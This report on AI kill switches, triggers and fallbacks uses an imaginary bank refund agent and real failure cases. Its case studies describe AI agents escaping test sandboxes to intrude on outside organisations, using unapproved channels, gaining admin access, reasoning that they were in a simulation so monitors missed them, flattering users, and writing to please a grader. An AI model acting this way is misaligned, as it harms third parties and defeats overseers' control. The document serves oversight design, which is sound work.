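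The bank could hire auditors for the night, or it could have software track the share of refunds approved. The software would probably detect the fault within an hour, unless wrong payments and wrong refusals cancelled out. If the duty manager then takes an hour to answer the phone and two hours to decide, and an engineer takes half an hour to stop the agent, the fault runs for four and a half hours and costs $22,500. The spare time is useful because the next fault may be worse. At a 60% error rate, the same response would cost $45,000.

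Nobody can reliably make a decision within 15 minutes at night, so the bank needs an automatic response to the fastest fault. The daily hold at $500,000 would come too late, because the agent would reach it after about two and a half hours, when the bank had lost more than nine times what it accepts from one incident. Genuine refunds average about $15,000 an hour, so the bank could add a second hold at $50,000 in any hour. The payment software would apply this hold about 14 minutes into the fault. A busy hour might occasionally trigger it, but that would only delay some payments until a person had looked at them.

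For a harm the board will not accept at all, such as a privacy leak, the formula gives no time to respond, so the bank has to rely on prevention.

### What does stopping cost?

Stopping the agent ends the losses from the fault, but customers still want their refunds. Staff can handle only 1,500 of the 10,000 requests that arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 8,500 a day, or about 350 an hour.

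Suppose the bank treats refunds as an important service and has set an impact tolerance of two days, the longest any customer should wait. The staff can clear 3,000 requests in that time. Once the queue is longer than 3,000, the customers at the end of it will wait too long unless the bank finds more capacity. The queue reaches that length about eight and a half hours after the stop. A kill switch without a fallback can therefore breach the impact tolerance by itself, even if the bank uses it correctly.

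The fallback has to be ready when the trigger fires, which is another reason for APRA to tie triggers to resilience objectives. A bank that stops the agent quickly but needs two days to assemble a replacement creates a second failure, because the agent's work goes undone in the meantime.

#### Building a fallback that can cope

A fallback does not have to perform as well as the agent. Suppose a simple set of rules can settle 6,000 routine fee requests a day and gets 4% of them wrong. That leaves 4,000 requests a day for the staff, so the backlog grows by 2,500 a day and reaches 3,000 in about 29 hours. If each request takes five minutes, the bank would need 26 more trained people to stop the backlog growing. It might be able to borrow them from other departments for a few days.

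The rules' errors would cost $9,600 a day, compared with $120,000 for the faulty agent. But their 4% error rate is twice the agent's limit, so the fallback would probably set off the same trigger soon after it started. The bank should approve a separate limit for the fallback in advance, with an expiry date. Without that date, the bank might run the fallback for months at a cost above the $8,219 a day it budgeted for the agent.

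The fallback must also not depend on whatever caused the original failure. If a broken data feed shows every customer as new, fallback rules that use the same feed will go wrong along with the agent. NIST advises firms to consider how a shutdown would affect upstream and downstream systems, and to review their backup arrangements regularly.

A fallback that relies on people can weaken over time because the staff get less practice. DIGIT reports that the FSB's final version lists workforce deskilling among the risks of AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, provides evidence of this from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without the tool, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28% of the time before the centres introduced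 AI and 22% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Auditing 400 cases a day gives the refund team some practice, provided that the auditors work out each answer themselves.

### Who may stop the agent, and who may restart it?

Stopping the agent should require less authority than restarting it. If a duty manager pauses it for an hour at night because of a false alarm, about 420 customers wait a little longer, and the agent can clear the queue when it resumes. If the alarm is real, waiting an hour to pause the agent costs $5,000. The duty manager should therefore be able to pause it without asking anyone. A longer stop is more disruptive, so the head of refunds should have to confirm it within a few hours.

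The bank also has to decide what happens if the duty manager doesn't answer. For refunds, the software could pause the agent after 15 minutes without a reply. For a system that screens payments, a pause might delay thousands of people's wages, so switching automatically to the fallback would be a better default.

The FSB says that people who oversee AI need enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Incentive is the easiest to overlook. A manager who is reprimanded for stopping the agent during a false alarm will hesitate next time, even if the written procedure allows it. The bank can address this by stating that it will not punish anyone for following a trigger that turns out to be a false alarm. The FSB also suggests assigning monitoring to staff who did not help build the system, and recording who is responsible at each stage of the system's life.

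The bank faces different pressures when it considers a restart, because the backlog is growing, customers are complaining, and the head of refunds wants the agent back. Someone from the independent risk function should therefore also have to agree. NIST recommends that firms set criteria for redeployment, look for the root cause and preserve the evidence that investigators may need. Engineers who rush to repair a system can easily overwrite the logs that show what went wrong.

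#### How much evidence is enough for a restart?

While staff handle the requests, the bank can test the repaired agent by repeating the side-by-side comparison it should have run before launch. The agent cannot make payments during the test, which produces 1,500 comparisons a day with little extra work.

Suppose the bank requires 1,000 test cases and allows up to 12 errors. If the true error rate is still 2%, the agent has only about a 4% chance of passing. If it is back to 1%, the agent has a 79% chance. If the bank allowed no errors, even an agent with a normal error rate would almost never pass. An agent that fails can take the test again, but every repeat gives a faulty agent another chance to pass by luck, so the bank should limit the number of attempts.

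Passing a test does not prove that the fault is gone. If the fault appears only when the bank charges its monthly fees, a test in the middle of the month will miss it. The bank should identify the cause before it restores the agent's full authority. If it can't, it could give the agent 1,000 requests a day at first. If the 30% fault returned, it would cost $500 an hour, and the bank would have 100 hours to respond instead of ten.

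Restarting the agent also leaves the earlier mistakes uncorrected. After ten hours at a 30% error rate, about 1,250 of the agent's 4,200 decisions are wrong, and nobody knows which ones. Rechecking all 4,200 at five minutes each takes about 350 hours, nearly three days' work for the entire refund team, who may also be busy with the fallback. Stopping the agent quickly leaves fewer decisions to recheck and reduces the financial loss.

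### What kinds of human oversight are there?

The FSB lists six common forms:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person approves every decision. This suits work in which accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving health insurance claims.
- **AI-in-the-loop:** people remain in control and use AI to help them monitor, for example by responding to automated alerts.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** a person steps in periodically or when needed, such as when a chatbot's customer becomes frustrated.
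- **Human-in-command:** people decide how much autonomy a system has and set its boundaries. The FSB intends this for highly autonomous systems such as agents.
- **Kill switch:** people can halt or constrain the system, either with a complete shutdown or by gradually handing its work to staff.
- **Contestability:** people affected by a decision can appeal, as when a customer believes that a loan refusal was biased.

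A bank can combine these forms of oversight and adjust the mix as conditions change. The FSB suggests setting triggers for moving from one form to another. For example, the refund agent might normally work with a human on the loop, but need human approval for every disputed purchase once its error rate passes 1.5%. In the final version, the FSB called for more intensive human oversight of agents in higher-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

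#### Oversight and control

The FSB's list combines control and oversight, which regulators and firms often confuse, according to *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025). The paper defines *control* as operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that prevent failures. *Oversight* either happens afterwards or is part of management and governance, and it detects failures, corrects them, or gives people an incentive to prevent future ones.

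On these definitions, the $500 cap on refunds and a kill switch are controls. The daily audit is oversight, and so is an appeal, because the customer has already received the wrong decision. A firm can have plenty of oversight and still be unable to prevent failures. Auditors may find dozens of bad refunds, but the agent will keep making them until somebody restricts or stops it. Manheim and Homewood conclude that oversight can prevent failures only if it leads to control. A good trigger links the two by turning a finding into an action.

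Controls require someone to define in advance what the system may do, which is fairly easy for a fuel pump but much harder for an agent that works in changing conditions. The bank therefore needs auditors to find the failures that nobody thought to block. Even a complete log of the agent's actions is of little help unless the auditors understand the work well enough to recognise a mistake.

Manheim and Homewood are particularly sceptical of arrangements in which a person approves decisions the system has effectively already made, which they call a "veneer of human oversight". Such arrangements can work, but they think the firm should have to explain why its design lets the person exercise judgement.

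### Do people notice AI errors?

Experiments show that people often follow wrong advice from a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

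Training does not seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases and access to a language model's advice to 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, while the others scored 85%.

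People who wait for an alert may stop looking for themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor a simulated flight. Some had an automatic aid that pointed out most of the events they had to respond to. When the aid missed an event, those students responded 59% of the time, although their instruments showed it. Students without the aid responded to 97% of the same events.

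None of these experiments tested bank staff, and the researchers planted errors more often than a good system would make them. The results probably overstate how well reviewers would catch errors in normal operation, since people find it harder to stay alert for rare mistakes. But a refund reviewer can often look up the right answer in the customer's file, which a radiologist cannot do.

The results matter most during an incident. Suppose the agent gets 30% of cases wrong and the bank has staff approve its recommendations. If the staff catch 40% of the errors, 18% of the final decisions will still be wrong, which is nine times the limit. The bank would do better to hide the agent's recommendation and have staff decide each case from the file, even though this takes longer.

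### Does someone need to be in the loop at all?

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop. For a bank that uses an AI agent to issue refunds, this would mean that a named person answers for the agent's results, whether or not anyone approves individual refunds.

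A clerk who approves 400 refunds in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each one and little influence over how the AI agent works. The head of refunds can change the agent's limits, hire more auditors or take the agent out of service. If the bank holds only the clerk responsible for mistakes, the people who could fix the system have less reason to do so.

A legal commentary on Mondaq warns that having a person in the loop will not fix a badly designed system. It cites a 2025 survey by the Institute of International Finance and the accountancy firm EY, in which financial firms reported safeguards such as performance monitoring, backup systems and kill switches. Most of these safeguards need some human judgement, but they don't require a person to approve every output.

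However, a bank that merely names an executive for each AI system will know whom to blame but will be no better at stopping a fault. The executive responsible for the agent cannot prevent a loss that happens in 15 minutes while they are asleep, but they can make sure beforehand that the payment software has a cap, that someone is on duty, and that the duty manager is free to act. Accountability improves safety mainly through such preparations.

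Human approval still makes sense for rare decisions with severe consequences. Someone who approves three large transfers a day can check each one properly. Whether approval helps depends on how many decisions the person faces, what information they have, and whether they can refuse without having to justify every delay.

Over time, fewer people are likely to do the underlying work. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* summarises the Mills Review's forecast that AI will take on a greater share of financial services work by 2030, while people move from carrying out tasks to setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes. This fits the officials' emphasis on accountability, but it makes it harder to hand the work back to people, because a bank whose staff only set boundaries may have nobody left who can decide 1,500 refunds a day.

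### What if a supplier runs the system?

A bank that rents its AI system from another company can usually stop sending it requests, reject its answers and cut off its access to the bank's own software. Only the supplier can retrain the model, change its hidden instructions or restore a withdrawn version. The bank can therefore contain a fault by itself but often cannot repair it.

Containment is easiest if the bank routes all requests and answers through software it controls. That software can keep its own logs, enforce the payment caps and send requests to the fallback when the supplier's system fails. The bank then doesn't have to wait for the supplier to respond. A four-hour wait alone would use up 40% of the time available for the 30% fault.

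AI inside a larger product is harder to contain. An insurer might buy a claims package that uses AI to sort incoming claims but has no separate switch for the sorting, so it would have to stop handling claims to stop the AI. The best time to ask for a separate switch is before signing the contract. The FSB notes that firms may need to monitor whether suppliers are adding AI to services that did not previously use it.

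The FSB recommends contract terms on monitoring, access to information, audits, business continuity, data and termination. A bank might turn these into specific rights:

| What could go wrong | Contract term that helps |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model and the answers get worse | 30 days' notice and early access for testing |
| The bank wants the previous version back | The old version stays available for 90 days after an update |
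| The supplier discovers a fault before the bank does | Notice within an hour, sent to the bank's duty manager |
| The bank cannot find the cause of a failure | Access to logs and a duty on the supplier to help investigate |
| The bank has to pay for a system it has stopped | A right to suspend use without paying a minimum fee |
| The supplier withdraws the service | A continuity plan and help with moving to another system |

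Compensation is a poor substitute for these rights. If the bank pays $20,000 a month and the contract refunds 10% of that after a serious failure, the bank recovers $2,000 after an incident that may have cost it $50,000. It still has to find and correct the wrong decisions.

Many banks will lack the bargaining power to get every term. The FSB says firms can use independent auditors or share the work through pooled audits, which would spread the cost. A bank can also judge a supplier by how it behaves. NIST's warning signs include irregular releases, sparse documentation and updates that do not work with earlier versions. NIST advises firms to apply their own risk tolerance to suppliers' systems and retire those that exceed it.

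If the bank cannot get notice of updates or keep an old version, it should give the system less authority and plan to rely on its fallback more often. The fallback may come from another supplier if that supplier's product runs on a different underlying model.

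## What do past failures show about missing or slow triggers?

The causes and costs of the refund agent's faults are known because the agent is imaginary. Real companies have to work these out after a failure, and few have published enough for outsiders to follow. The best-documented cases include a trading loss in 2012, a failed home-buying business in 2021 and several incidents at AI developers in 2025 and 2026. In some, people saw a warning but no rule required them to act on it. In others, the company's measurements were too coarse or too late to give a useful warning.

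### Warnings that nobody had to act on

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its automated systems, which did not use AI, split customers' orders into smaller ones, sent them to trading venues, and stopped when it had filled the original order. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the system's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function that could no longer tell when an order was complete, and on 1 August a new type of order activated that function.

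The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) found that Knight's trading system sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares. It lost more than $460 million.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated emails that named the faulty system and the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, so nobody acted on these warnings before trading began at 9:30.

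Once trading started, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they passed the limit in about one second. Knight's monitoring screen raised no alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone watching it had to know them already.

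Knight had also given its technology staff no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. At one point they rolled back the new code on the seven servers that were working properly. This made things worse because the fault was in the old code, and the rollback activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had one for some strategies. It had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

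A US rule already required brokers to block orders that would exceed preset capital thresholds, so the main change after Knight Capital's failure was enforcement. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including whether its capital thresholds blocked orders automatically. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to consider their own controls in light of the case. Among its failings, Knight had no procedure for halting a system when it behaved abnormally.

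People's warnings can be as easy to overlook as automated emails. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's published principles discourage sycophancy, so the model was not operating as intended, but none of the company's launch tests measured sycophancy.

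OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it launched a model update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback, and launched the update.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and its trials relied partly on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a test of approval, even if it wins that approval by flattery. Siva's question about whether a trigger is independent of the system applies here too. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, but OpenAI had no rule for how much weight to give it.

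After the launch, OpenAI acted fairly quickly. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that the model was not behaving as expected. It changed the model's instructions that night and began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used the product each week. OpenAI gave no estimate of the harm but acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional reliance.

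OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, even when the only evidence is a rough measure or a tester's judgement. Someone still has to decide how much concern is enough to block a launch. A firm could set a specific trigger, for instance by requiring a targeted test before launch whenever two testers independently report the same concern.

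OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update properly, because it expected the effects to be subtle. A business using ChatGPT to answer customers would have had to notice the change for itself.

### Problems that appeared late in the numbers

Zillow Offers, a business run by the US property website Zillow, used price forecasts to buy homes and then tried to resell them at a profit. Like a lender waiting to see which loans default, it could not fully check a purchase price until it sold the home.

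Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. On 17 October Bloomberg reported that the company was pausing new offers for the rest of the year. Zillow blamed a labour shortage, but according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) it soon became clear that the company had been overpaying for homes. On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business.

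Zillow Group (2021) reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it expected to get back. That is roughly $31,000 for every home it bought in the third quarter. The company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought.

Those further losses show why pausing new offers may not end a company's losses. RISMedia (2021) reported that about 8,200 homes were under contract. Suppose a company agrees to buy 100 homes a day and completes each purchase 60 days later. When it stops making offers, it still has 6,000 homes to buy. To limit its losses, it needs a trigger that fires about two months before it wants its purchases to end.

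Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the unpredictability in forecasting home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". This implies that the company had expected some error, but Barton did not mention a level at which it would stop buying. A cap on unsold homes would not have depended on a forecast, but it could have halted buying unnecessarily, because a growing business often buys more than it sells, and Zillow said that limited resale capacity had delayed some sales.

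A better trigger might not have saved the business. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes a letter to shareholders in which Zillow said that reaching a profitable size would take too much capital and make its earnings too volatile. That is largely a judgement about risk appetite. Zillow cut a quarter of its workforce and wound the business down over several quarters. Winding down protected Zillow from further losses but, unlike the SEC's case against Knight, set no standard for other companies that buy homes this way.

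Anthropic had faster feedback in August 2025 but could not interpret it. *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that on 5 August a fault began sending 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the first fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

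Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August. It corrected the first fault, which had lasted 30 days, on 4 September and made its last rollback for the others on 12 September. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public status log, lists the incident as resolved on 17 September.

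Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The small share of affected requests would also have made the fault hard to detect in any overall average. If users rejected 5% of normal answers and 25% of answers from the wrong servers, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall rejection rate from 5% to 5.16%. Anthropic would need ratings for about 167,000 answers to distinguish that rise from chance, using the three-standard-deviation threshold of a control chart. If 16% of requests were affected, the rate would rise to 8.2%, and about 420 ratings would be enough.

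If the company had measured each group of servers separately, a few dozen ratings could have revealed the problem on the first day. The refund agent's second-language customers were also hard to see because they were not measured separately. Staff also need to be able to trace a change in the numbers to its cause. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately link them to that day's traffic change, because such changes were routine.

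Privacy rules slowed the investigation further by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the live system, and tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

### AI agents that left their test environments

AI developers test whether their models can find and exploit security weaknesses, usually in environments with no internet access. They often switch off the models' normal safeguards during these tests to measure what the models can do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left such an environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

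OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first unintended internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, along with agents communicating through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. The next warning came on 4 July, when the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The leaders who handled it didn't know about the communication between agents or understand its importance. OpenAI opened a security incident, closed the weakness it had found, rebuilt the service and resumed testing, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

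Like Knight in 2011, OpenAI repaired the fault it could see and carried on. A rule that tests could restart only once the cause was known might not have helped, because the security team had a plausible cause. A more useful rule would have required the team to ask everyone who worked with the agents whether they had seen anything similar.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the first internet access, and the company began stopping the tests that day. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

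OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

The most useful change would be to require staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Knight left its system running while staff looked for the cause. The time limit still has to suit the system, because 30 minutes would have covered two-thirds of the disaster at Knight. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut systems down automatically. It is also writing clearer rules on who may stop a test and who may approve a restart.

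OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began the check on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The company searched 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. An outside testing company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected to the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

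Anthropic needed months to notice the problem but less than a day to stop the tests. One reason for the delay, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), is that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Anthropic now uses software that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

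The first review also missed a set of records. Anthropic (2026) later reported that these contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. The software that blocks actions in real time reliably caught them. But monitors that check a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because its reasoning repeatedly included the claim that it was in a simulation. Like confidence scores, this check relied on the system's own account, whereas a trigger that fires when a test machine contacts any outside address does not.

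In one incident, the model stopped by itself after recognising that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack. A company should not rely on such restraint in place of a trigger.

OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the internet because of a misconfigured environment at Irregular. Two competing developers had relied on the same outside company to isolate their tests, and sharing a contractor is another way separate systems can fail together.

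European regulators have not yet decided how to respond. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers were contesting whether the exemption applies. If it covers these tests, the law will regulate models least at the stage when developers deliberately switch off their safeguards.

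### How much can these cases prove?

The cases provide good evidence about how triggers fail. Knight's staff, OpenAI's testers and the OpenAI team that saw the agents' activity in May all had warnings in time, and a rule requiring a pause could have prevented much of the harm. Such a rule would have done little for Anthropic in early August 2025 or April 2026, because its measurements showed nothing clear to act on and it first needed better detection.

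Past failures cannot show how often triggers work, because companies rarely publish the faults that triggers stop early. If triggers stopped 95 of every 100 serious faults, and companies published all five failures but only one of the 95 successes, readers of the published cases would think that triggers usually fail.

Anthropic's August follow-up describes one of these rare successes. In February 2026 its staff noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, a sign that it was learning to please its grader. The company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had encouraged the behaviour. But staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, and Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing them.

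Developers may never discover some failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, after finding this gap, Anthropic concluded that it was more likely to have similar problems it did not know about. According to The Decoder, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. If those logs included problems that triggers stopped early, researchers could begin to estimate how often triggers work.

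Most of the accounts also come from the companies involved. The SEC's findings on Knight are an exception, although Knight settled without admitting or denying them. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an independent analysis of the OpenAI incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and the alert that finally stopped the tests. Anthropic claims its normal safeguards would have prevented its first three incidents. Casar (2026), a US congressman, objected that nobody outside the company could check this while it withheld the records. Anthropic has released the record of the most serious incident and agreed to give METR wide access to the others.

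A company's first explanation of an incident is often incomplete, so a firm that redesigns its triggers within days may be solving the wrong problem. Zillow initially blamed a labour shortage. OpenAI first blamed its sycophantic update on too much emphasis on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' concerns. In July Anthropic described its test incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in its models, but it later concluded that the models had been reckless and had disregarded evidence that their targets were real.

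Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were, and Knight's 97 emails now seem like an obvious alarm. To tell how many false alarms a trigger based on such emails would have caused, we would need to know how many similar emails staff received on ordinary days.

The table compares the cases, counting the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic separately.

| Case | What the company intended | Signal | Limit set in advance | Who could stop it | Time taken | Cost |
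|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Stop sending orders once the customer's order is full | 97 emails before the market opened, then a growing position | $2 million on one account, with no automatic stop | Technology staff, without guidance on when to disconnect | 45 minutes of trading | Over $460 million |
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Resell homes at a profit | Three homes bought for each one sold, then falling resale estimates | No stopping point mentioned in the chief executive's explanation | Zillow's management | New offers paused in October, closure announced on 2 November | About $550 million in expected losses, and a quarter of jobs |
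| GPT-4o, 2025 | A helpful model that does not flatter | Testers' unease before launch, users' reactions after it | None for sycophancy | OpenAI | About five days from first release to completed rollback | No estimate published |
| Claude, 2025 | The same quality of answer from every server | Complaints from early August | None that separated the faults from normal variation | Anthropic | 30 days for the first fault | No estimate published |
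| OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Agents stay inside the test environment | Activity seen in late May, an outage on 4 July, an alert on 19 July | No internet access, but no reasoning monitor on these tests | OpenAI staff, without clear enough rules on escalation | 54 days from first internet access | Intrusion at Hugging Face, delayed training of new models |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Claude attacks only simulated targets | Test records that the company had mostly only sampled | Models told they had no internet access, but the connection was open | Anthropic | Months to notice, less than a day to stop | Intrusions at outside organisations, paused tests |

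## How do organisations test whether their triggers work?

Knight Capital had set a $2 million position limit, and its staff could watch the unwanted position grow on a screen. If Knight had run a test with a larger position, it would have found that exceeding the limit triggered no response. Each part of such a system can look sound to the team that owns it, so firms tend to discover a missing connection between the parts during a real incident.

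A trigger works only if the signal detects the fault, people or software respond, and the fallback handles the workload. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed only about 73% of the time. A bank that has tested only its monitors may therefore know little about how an incident would end.

### Ways to test

The easiest way to test a signal is a replay, in which the bank runs the records of a past incident through its current monitors and notes when the trigger would have fired. Anthropic did this with its new monitors after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. The refund team could replay the week of a faulty update, along with a few quiet months to count false alarms. But a replay covers only faults that have already happened, and engineers have often tuned the monitor on the same incident.

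The bank can cover other faults by planting them. It might set every customer's account age to zero in a copy of the data, or change some correct decisions to wrong ones. Planted cases can end up in live use, as Knight's test data did in 2011. The bank should therefore mark them so that the payment software blocks them, and hide the mark from the auditors.

Before launch, the bank can use *shadow running*, which means running the new system alongside the old one without letting it affect customers. The bank can then see what each indicator normally looks like and set trigger levels from real traffic. But it can't see whether customers would complain about the new system's decisions or how fraudsters would adapt to them, because those decisions never take effect.

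A limited release brings in those reactions on a small scale. Suppose the bank sends 500 of the 10,000 daily requests to a new version of the agent and audits 400 of them. If the new version gets 2% wrong, the trigger fires after about two and a half days, just as it would at full volume. Until then, it makes about five more errors a day than normal, instead of 100. The bank needs another 33 hours of auditing a day, since the old version still needs its own audits.

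None of these methods shows whether anyone will respond. In a *tabletop exercise*, the people who would handle an incident hear a scenario, such as a sudden jump in approvals at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, and each explains what they would do. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that the authority to shut off a bank's AI must exist before an incident, because committees that share responsibility tend to stall when speed matters. An afternoon's exercise can reveal that two managers each think the other has that authority, but it doesn't test whether the shut-off switch works.

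To test the switch, the people and the fallback together, a bank needs a stop drill, in which it actually stops the system, preferably without warning the staff. Customers have to wait while the drill runs.

In a supplier-exit test, the bank acts as if its supplier had withdrawn the service. It retrieves its data, moves some of the work to another supplier or its own staff, and times the process. APRA found that few firms had tested this. The supplier may have agreed in the contract to help with a move, but instructions written for one model can produce worse answers from another, and the bank will probably not find out until it tests the move. It could send the second supplier copies of 500 requests a day for a week, which would mean paying both suppliers for that week and using some staff time.

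### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Planted faults that set off the trigger ÷ all planted faults | Counting faults that somebody noticed but that did not set off the trigger |
| False-alarm rate | False alarms per month of normal operation | Reporting the share of alerts that are false, which also depends on how often real faults occur |
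| Time to detect | From the start of the fault until the trigger fires | Starting the clock at the first complaint |
| Time to decide | From the trigger until someone orders a response | Leaving out the time an alert sits unread |
| Time to stop | From the order until the last harmful action | Stopping the clock when someone presses the switch, although queued payments still go out |
| Time to recover | From the last harmful action until customers get service within the impact tolerance | Counting a fallback that has started but can't keep up |

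The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a trigger that fired every day would detect every fault. The longer the bank takes to detect a fault, decide what to do and stop the system, the more money it loses. A slow recovery also keeps customers waiting.

The average time to stop the agent can be misleading. If nine drills take two hours and the tenth takes 20 hours, the average is under four hours. The bank should also report the slowest drill, because a fault that runs for 20 hours could cost twice what the bank is willing to lose in one incident.

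### A drill for the refund agent

Suppose the bank wants to rehearse the fault that gives the agent a 30% error rate, at which losses would reach $50,000 in ten hours. A tester from the risk function copies real decisions and alters some of them so that 30% of the cases in the auditors' queue are wrong. Only the tester, the chief risk officer and an observer know about the drill, and the observer can call it off if a real problem appears.

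The tester starts at 4:40 p.m. on a Thursday, when the auditors are checking 50 cases an hour:

| Step | Clock | Time taken | Loss so far if the fault were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors begin | 4:40 p.m. | – | $0 |
| Auditors record the ninth error and the alert goes out | 5:34 p.m. | 54 minutes | $4,500 |
| Duty manager orders a stop | 9:24 p.m. | 3 hours 50 minutes | About $23,700 |
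| Last payment leaves | 10:10 p.m. | 46 minutes | $27,500 |
| Fallback begins settling requests | 12:40 a.m. | 2 hours 30 minutes | $27,500 |

The bank passes the test because it stops the agent after five and a half hours. But by the time the auditors recorded their ninth planted error, they had seen 14 and missed five. If they had caught them all, the trigger would have fired after about 36 minutes.

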